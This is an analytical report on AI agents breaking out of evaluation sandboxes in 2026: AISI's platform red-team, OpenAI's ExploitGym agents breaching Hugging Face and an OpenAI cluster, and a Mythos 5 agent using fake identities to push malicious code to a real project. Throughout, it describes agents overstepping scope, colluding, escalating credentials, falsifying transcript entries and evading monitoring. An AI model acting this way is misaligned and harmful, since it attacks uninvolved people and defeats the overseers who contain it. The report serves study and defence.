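Exploiting the flaw took five independent steps in sequence. Together they let an ordinary user move laterally through the platform and access other users' data and running jobs. The victims did not have to click on anything or make a mistake.

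An ordinary researcher's account could therefore reach other researchers' data, although the permissions were supposed to prevent this. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is plausible for any long chain, because a reviewer who checks one setting at a time can find each of five settings acceptable without considering what they allow together. Blocking any one of the steps would have closed this route, which matters when using findings to set permissions.

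The models also found ways to escalate privileges, mistakes in access control and weaknesses in the supply chain (the outside software the platform depends on). AISI has fixed the critical flaws. Every model it used found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones combined several flaws into an attack. An older or cheaper model can therefore help defenders find flaws to fix. Estimating how far an internal agent could get requires testing the strongest model the organization might deploy, because a weaker one may find the same flaws but fail to combine them.

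The five steps of this route aren't comparable to the 32 of The Last Ones, because evaluators can divide an attack into as many steps as they like. The more important difference is that nobody had planted this route. AISI's engineers had built the platform, with real defences, for their colleagues to use, and didn't know the route was there.

One model found the attack using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. These figures exclude staff pay. Three teams took part, and even one engineer's pay for the two weeks would probably have exceeded the token bill, so the price of the model hardly matters to a defender. An attacker who already has a researcher's login and is content to let an agent work alone may pay little more than £150, though someone would first have to build the agent.

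One of AISI's monitoring systems raised no security alert about the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one identified some of it as abnormal.

### What the researcher's account bought the testers

AISI gave the agent a researcher's access, so none of the two weeks was spent on breaking in. The standard of success was also clear, because AISI knew what a researcher was allowed to read and could count anything the agent read beyond that as a finding. An agent that starts from a bare foothold spends much of its early effort gaining access that an employee already has, and the run may end before the agent reaches the controls that separate one employee's access from another's.

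An agent that a researcher starts from their own shell has this position from the outset, so the first factor, the probability of being in position, is 1. Many agents start with less access. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a sandboxed agent on the same platform that, when told to explore, identified the institute and learned about part of its infrastructure. A description of what an agent knows at the start can therefore go out of date soon after the agent begins work, even if nobody changes its permissions.

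Because AISI told the agents to attack, the exercise doesn't measure the second factor, the probability that an agent attempts something harmful. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports an unprompted attempt in a different AISI test, also of cyber tasks, in which a model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems and set off an alert.

Even the third factor, the chance of success, remains uncertain. AISI reports that a model found the route, but not how many runs it made or how many failed. The budget would have covered at most six runs at close to £150 each, or more if runs were cheaper. One success in six runs would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of under 1% to about 64%. The exercise shows that a current model could find the route, which is enough reason to fix it. Estimating the success rate well enough to multiply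 it by an attempt rate would require many repeated runs from the same start.

It is also hard to generalize from one platform. Even if AISI's platform had been picked at random from all research platforms, finding a usable route on it would show, at 95% confidence, only that at least 5% of such platforms have one. It wasn't picked at random, and the bias could go either way. The institute employs security specialists and has reason to be careful, but it also has to let researchers run untrusted code, which many companies can forbid.

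The result is also a snapshot, because AISI has since tightened the controls around its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026) and the models have improved. NCSC gave its view of that improvement in the title of its December publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A repeat of the exercise would therefore pit stronger attackers against a better-defended platform, and it isn't obvious which change would matter more.

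### Government code that anyone can read

Shortly before AISI published its results, the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre reported a similar project with a very different starting position. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons, with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, in which teams from nine government organizations used AI models to look for weaknesses in public code repositories. The UK government publishes its new source code by default, so the models had no account, no place on a network and no information that an outsider lacked. In that respect the project resembles an external penetration test, except that the teams mainly read code instead of attacking running services.

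The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. AISI's five-step route cost up to £150, but the two figures are for different kinds of result. The 407 findings include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected against in other ways, as well as critical ones that could have let attackers bypass a login, expose data or run their own code on a government service. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

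Like AISI, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that the models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. One team dealt with this by passing each repository through six stages, in which agents challenged the conclusions of the previous stage. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism existed, the sort of correction AISI's engineers had had to make themselves. A team member still checked everything by hand before passing it on.

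Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the results to a model as leads. Other agents then tried to combine individual findings into attack chains. Code review can therefore suggest a chain like the one at AISI, but somebody has to try it on a running system to learn whether a protection stops it.

The Coordination Centre concluded that how a team organized the work mattered more than which model it used, and that many models scan code about equally well. This seems to conflict with AISI's observation that only the most capable models chained flaws together, but the difference in tasks probably explains it. A team can break code review into small pieces that a weaker model handles well, whereas an autonomous agent on a live platform has to keep track of a long attack by itself.

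An attacker who starts outside can also gain a position inside. One of the critical weaknesses would have let an outsider run code in the automated processes behind an important government digital service, and potentially obtain the credentials those processes used. AISI had given its agents a foothold of this general kind. The hackathons therefore provide a little evidence about the first factor, which AISI's exercise assumed, although a weakness in code does not show that a break-in would succeed.

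The government's count of flaws has since grown. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reported that AI testing under the name Project Dromos found more than 1,300 in 18 departments. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also planned to extend its own pilot to closed-source systems in a second phase. Results from that phase would need separate reporting, because a model that reads private code starts with knowledge that an outsider would first have to steal.

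## A sandbox with a shared credential: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

AISI chose its agents' starting position and knew what it contained, but OpenAI was wrong about the position of its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in a test environment it believed was sealed off. The agents got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Six days after that intrusion ended, agents in another run gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters (a group of machines managed together), although their instructions were to attack only a practice target.

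### The position OpenAI intended

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the flag, as proof.

On July 21, in its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and wrote that the agents could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes the design in more detail. Each run had its own container, a walled-off computing environment with a command line and programming tools. The container had no direct internet access, whereas the agents in AISI's incident of the same month had open access from the start. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory downloaded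 each package from the internet and kept a copy. OpenAI also intended agents in separate runs to have no contact with one another.

Two features of this design gave the agents more access than OpenAI intended. Many workloads (training and test jobs) logged in to the package service with the same credential, and the service had internet access so that it could download packages. An agent that could make the service act on its behalf could therefore reach whatever the service could reach, because the container controlled only the agent's direct connections.

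The agents were also less separated from one another than they looked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that ordinary permission to install packages was enough for one agent to notice and contact others. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI systems. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident.

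| Part of the starting position | What OpenAI intended | What the agents had |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | A container without direct internet access | A container connected to a service that had internet access |
| Credentials | A login for installing packages | Until early July, a login that many workloads shared and that agents could turn into administrator rights |
| Information | The task and its files | The same, plus whatever other agents had left on the package service |
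| Tools | A command line, programming tools and packages | The same, in some runs with far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow |
| Instructions | Break into one target through one weakness | The same, though often impossible to carry out, plus requests from other agents |
| Safeguards | A sandbox to make up for the reduced safeguards on the models | A sandbox with flaws that nobody had yet discovered |

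OpenAI correctly said that the containers never had direct internet access, and it repeated this in an update on July 28. But its description didn't cover indirect connections, which an agent can also use.

### From the package service to a research cluster

| Date in 2026 | What the agents held | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | The shared credential | Administrator rights on the package service |
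| July 5–6 | OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads | – |
| July 8 | Access to the rebuilt package service | The internet, through that service |
| July 10 | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, found in public data | User accounts that could write to Hugging Face |
| July 11–13 | Those credentials, and others taken from Hugging Face's servers | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
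| July 19 | Key material that earlier runs had left behind | Administrator rights on the package service, then on an OpenAI cluster |

In late May, agents in training runs reached the internet through the package service, and an internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used the shared credential to gain administrator rights on the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

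The agents kept their administrator rights for more than a week and used the service so heavily that it went down late on July 4. Responders then found an unauthorized administrator account. They took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. They brought a rebuilt service online early on July 6, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

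Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI had closed one route, but the agents found another through the same service. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cites release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws in Artifactory. Blocking one step closes one route, as on AISI's platform, but a service with several undiscovered flaws may have others.

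The agents started as outsiders at Hugging Face, with no account. They got in by using flaws in Hugging Face's systems together with users' credentials they found already exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained full control of at least one production machine and administrator-equivalent access to a cluster. They went from a single server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also obtained credentials for the company's private network and internal messaging platform. They altered a private code repository, but none of their changes went into a release.

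Agents in cyber ranges start inside the network, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had to gain that access themselves. One break-in isn't enough to estimate how often agents would succeed, but it shows that agents without inside access can gain a foothold in a real company's production network.

Hugging Face also had a security team, which the cyber ranges lack. The team cut the agents off on July 13, about 46 hours after they first ran a command on one of the company's servers, but by then the agents had already collected the credentials and the code. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on July 12, which made the team's task easier. They could not determine why those agents stopped.

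### What earlier runs left behind

On July 13, before the attack ended, agents also broke into the rebuilt package service and stole the key it uses to sign administrator logins. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, so the key remained valid.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found the key material in a part of the service's storage that they could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with what was needed to use it. The new agents made themselves administrators of the package service and from there gained administrator rights on the cluster. That day, agents also read 956 entries in the system where OpenAI keeps its secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

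This run nominally started from the same kind of sandbox as the others, but its agents could already reach an administrator's key that other agents had stolen, so they did not have to find the flaw that made the theft possible. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would credit the model with the other agents' work. The run does show that the model could recognize the key and use it, but that capability is much more common than the ability to find an unknown flaw.

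Let S₀ be the position that evaluators give to every run, and Lᵢ whatever run i leaves where later runs can find it. If nobody cleans up, run k starts from

Sₖ = S₀ ∪ L₁ ∪ … ∪ Lₖ₋₁

The reach of Sₖ can only grow from one run to the next. Cleaning up means deleting what a run leaves behind and replacing every key or password an agent may have copied, because deleting one copy of a key doesn't stop another from working.

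Leftovers from earlier runs also distort success rates. Suppose 1,000 runs take place in sequence, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. With a full reset between runs, one run would escape on average. If the first agent to escape leaves its method behind and every later run uses it, the average rises to about 368, even though the model is no more skilled. The runs are also no longer independent, so a confidence interval that assumes they are would be far too narrow.

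OpenAI performed one thorough reset. The rebuilt service of July 6 started without any of the messages and files that agents had exchanged before then, but agents were in contact with one another again by July 8. OpenAI says the internal research model had been in training during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and get onto the internet. It also found that training had rewarded some behaviour of this kind. Wiping a server does not remove what a model has learned, which is part of the information it starts with.

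The agents had also stored files and credentials in accounts with outside companies between July 9 and 13. Resetting OpenAI's own machines would not have removed them. The starting position of a run therefore includes any outside storage that agents from earlier runs could access, at least if the new agents can reach the internet.

### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

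Part of this difference may arise because agents with harder tasks work for longer. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to contact others, and it had also trained the internal model to be persistent. The figures are consistent with agents looking for another way when they can't succeed in the permitted one, but they do not separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long one.

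The unsolved tasks may not be the only ones that are impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. If that is right, models must have obtained the flag in some other way for at least 70 of the 700 tasks that count as solved. OpenAI's grader would have accepted those answers because it checked the flag, not how the agent got it.

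Contact with other agents mattered a great deal. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but only a few declined to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

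The rate of over 90% applies to agents that other agents had already recruited. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments had no part in the attack. An agent's propensity to cause harm can therefore change during a run as it gets new information, and a test of one agent working alone would miss the effect of recruitment.

These agents had orders to break into something, so the incident gives little direct evidence about agents with ordinary jobs. OpenAI's review of its training runs gives a little more. On May 8, an agent that was completing a spreadsheet could not open the documents it needed because it had no internet access, so it tried to compromise the package service to get them. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which the website did not let it set, so it gave itself full control of its machine and changed the time that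 way. Neither task involved security. OpenAI picked these two cases from a very large number of training runs, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they show that the second factor isn't zero for office work.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation to find out the most the models could do. The filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products were off. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products use to keep a model within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions in its coding product, Codex. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations.

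Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial AI models refused to process the attack logs for the company's analysts because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can drop by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in production. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent's set-up affects how likely it is to misbehave as well as what it can do. A company that buys an agent should not assume that the agent will misbehave as often as the same model did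 in OpenAI's sandbox.

The size of the drop is uncertain. OpenAI's technical report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to the Codex set-up in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. The wording "can drop" suggests the best result rather than the average. OpenAI also doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs, and it takes many runs to establish a small rate.

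Even a hundredfold drop may be too small when a company runs so many agents. A proportional cut would have reduced the 700 attackers to seven. That might have been enough, since one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and one ran the first command on Hugging Face's servers. But most of the 700 joined an effort that others had begun, and with so few agents looking for a way out, that effort might never have started. The chance of an attack could therefore have fallen by much less or much more than a factor of 100.

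The reduced safeguards also limit what OpenAI's result means for its own staff. The production set-up doesn't help with the less restricted research models that Kwon and Casper describe unless someone applies it to them.

### Where the accounts differ

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that the intruder was an autonomous AI system but not whose it was. It reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It later published a full reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The first of these took place on an outside company's machine that the agents used as a base, so Hugging Face's timeline begins two days before OpenAI's date for the compromise.

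The two companies agree on the main sequence. Hugging Face adds that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. OpenAI's list of what the agents reached is longer than the one in the first disclosure, as expected of a report written six weeks later. Hugging Face found no tampering with its published packages, which fits OpenAI's statement that the altered code never went into a release.

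The agents' motive was harder to explain. Hugging Face and, in July, OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and came to think that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

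The agents already had a way to work out the flags, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. In August, OpenAI likewise described many of the agents as working to satisfy a check that did not exist. Their motive matters for prevention because agents that want to know how they will be graded have a reason to search any system that might hold a clue. Storing the solutions securely might have removed the temptation if the agents had wanted only the solutions.

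OpenAI writes that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to manipulate their records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI and the reviewers may be referring to different logs, or may disagree about what counts as affecting one. The falsified entries the reviewers found were all small and easy to spot, but more careful ones would have been harder to find. Evaluators who rely on an agent's transcript to establish what it did should therefore compare the transcript with records from systems the agent can't control.

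The accounts of how OpenAI found out also changed. On July 21, the company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, the alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and concerned the agents' actions on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI linked those actions to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week earlier.

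The independent reviewers took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information. The reviewers say that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, to analyze it. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The counts of motives come from this analysis and are rough.

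The review also covered events only through July 13, so it did not examine those of July 19. Nor did it assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another incident. The best example of leftovers changing a starting position therefore comes from OpenAI's own account, which outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to check. The account is probably broadly correct, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a second failure.

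### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first repair, on July 5 and 6, dealt with a credential and a flaw, while its changes after July 20 deal with the connections themselves. OpenAI removed the package service from its research containers. It is restricting outbound connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, and it bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or indirectly. If such a workload needs internet material for a specific purpose, it can use only a service that holds stored copies.

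OpenAI now requires code written by high-risk models to run in a virtual machine, which isolates it from the host more strictly than a container does. Two independent layers of controls, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster, restrict network access. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own limits, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services. It assumes that agents will find unknown flaws and wants a failure in one layer to leave the others intact.

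This design would have made the July attack harder at several points. How well it works depends on whether its layers fail independently. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when the failures are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time when they share a cause, such as an administrator credential that controls both. The agents that became cluster administrators on July 19 held credentials of roughly that kind. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly, which could reveal such shared causes before an evaluation does.

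OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved them by studying this incident, so that result is weak evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar one. Monitoring also depends on staff acting on alerts, and the evaluation continued even though the June 27 alert reached the right people.

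Researchers told reporters that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Network and credential controls mostly limit what an agent can reach and how likely it is to succeed. They do little to reduce how often it tries, and with enough attempts it may find a flaw that everyone has missed. OpenAI is also trying to reduce these attempts by training its models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI tested these measures in smaller runs.

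## Open internet access: the UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

OpenAI's agents had to find their own way onto the internet, whereas AISI gave its agents open internet access in the same month. Some of AISI's agents used it to target people who had nothing to do with the test. The case shows how including internet access in a starting position can extend agents' reach to outsiders, although AISI ran no comparison group without it.

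### 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs across the two ranges. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems and had to retrieve a flag from the simulated network. AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

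Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine Mythos 5 runs with such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
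|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | under 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same true rate, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Mythos 5 was therefore probably the more prone, but little more is clear. GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate could be one run in a thousand or one in seven.

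Even these wide intervals are too narrow because the runs, like OpenAI's, were not all independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The count of 19 actions is even less informative, because most of them were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

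AISI found that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, so an evaluator who checked only whether the sandbox held would have recorded 122 passes. The sandbox protected AISI, as intended, but did not protect anyone on the internet.

### Malicious code for a real project

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, apparently to gain access to the practice network. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*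 (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several cases came close, because people's vigilance had stopped the agent and no technical barrier would have done so reliably.

General network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of July 28, and the team stopped every run within an hour. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions as they ran.

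The agent had not been given credentials for GitHub or the project, but it didn't need any because anyone can open an account and propose a change to a public project. An agent that starts with open internet access can therefore use any service that accepts strangers, and can try to persuade the people there to act for it. A list of the agent's permissions would not show this. AISI had opened the connection for downloads, but an agent can also use it to send messages and upload files.

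AISI cautions that its test conditions don't reflect how developers make these models available to the public. That is true of the general public, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organizations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. A test without classifiers is therefore more realistic for those organizations than for the public.

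### The causes AISI names

AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence in pursuing its task, and names several contributing conditions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. The challenge was also hard in itself, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. This is consistent with the role of unsolved tasks in the OpenAI incident. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

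Open access made these actions possible but did not by itself cause them. The other five models had the same access and took no such actions in 44 runs. If the runs were independent and each had a 21% chance of such actions, the rate for Mythos 5, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 30,000. Some of those models may have behaved well only because they lacked the skill to get that far.

AISI had also not told the agents to keep away from outsiders or to avoid deceiving people. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the incident record's summary of the task lists two subnets and a logging server as out of scope, all of them part of the test set-up. The agent's standing instructions told it not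 to give up if its first approach failed. A human penetration tester would not need to be told to leave outsiders alone, since attacking people who have not consented is a crime.

### Replaying the attack with different information

The follow-up, published in October, tested some of these explanations by changing what the agent knew. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, edited it, and let the model continue. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet.

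They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the real people involved, and then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence, such as the fact that a maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainers were not authorized targets, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the flag.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 clarifications. When the researchers questioned it directly, however, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

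The agent's behaviour did change when the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 then continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). The clarifications had already described the maintainers as out of scope, so the explicit order seems to have made the difference. The lack of such an order was probably an important cause of the incident, although 12% is still a high rate of disobedience.

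The 12% figure may not apply to ordinary tests, because evaluators usually put scope rules in the prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably. In the replays, the order appeared in a summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, so the agent received contradictory instructions.

The replays also began partway through an attack. The agent already had a false account and had posted a first malicious message, so the experiment measured whether a model would stop an attack, not whether it would start one. The researchers ran 225 replays with each of ten models, and the model continued the attack in 42% of all replays. Models that did not continue typically left the earlier malicious message in place.

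Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was a real person. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding tool, and took this as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers use such tools. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be the intended one. This argument is circular, but it suggests how a faulty prompt could do damage. An agent that sees no solution inside the test but assumes one exists has a reason to treat outsiders as part of the exercise.

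All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 replays a second model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task. They suspect that rewarding finished tasks in training encourages it, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

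### A hundred simulated scenarios

The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack someone outside the stated scope.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
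|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
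| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both rates were zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more skilful model that reasoned like GPT-5.5, or an environment with fewer obstacles, could produce a much higher rate.

The models' suspicions about the test complicate the comparison. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it believed the targets were real. Its attacks were still outside the scope set by its instructions.

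According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment of the AISI case found severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had already found similar behaviour in its own tests. It disclosed three incidents on July 30 and added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

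The starting position in these incidents is public. An outside partner built the tests, which required an agent to retrieve a flag from a target machine. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. The cyber safeguards were off, as they were at AISI. Each agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

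Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the agent used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

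Mythos 5 had the same kind of outward access in this case as in AISI's, but it got further. This was partly because PyPI does not require a maintainer's approval before a new package goes online, whereas the attack in AISI's case needed a person to approve it.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500, compared with nine of 43 runs at AISI. The difference between these rates is a poor measure of how dangerous the tests were relative to each other, because Anthropic's figure covers several models and many different tasks, and agents that could have reached the internet may never have tried.

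In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after replaying parts of the transcripts with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's flat statements that the maintainers were real had no such effect, perhaps because they appeared alongside a plan to attack the maintainers.

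Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In both investigations, information about permission changed the model's behaviour, while some of the information that the target was real did not, though each finding comes from one model in one scenario. The research model held back less reliably and continued the attack in most replays.

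Anthropic also built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's hundred scenarios, the rates for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%, respectively. The studies counted different actions, so the gap does not measure the effect of making a task impossible within its scope, but it does show that a low rate in one test does not guarantee a low rate in another.

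Anthropic sees some real improvement from training. Its newest models showed the least biased reasoning in a separate test, and adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning further. Awareness of being tested is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference between the models, but these results don't show how much it explains.

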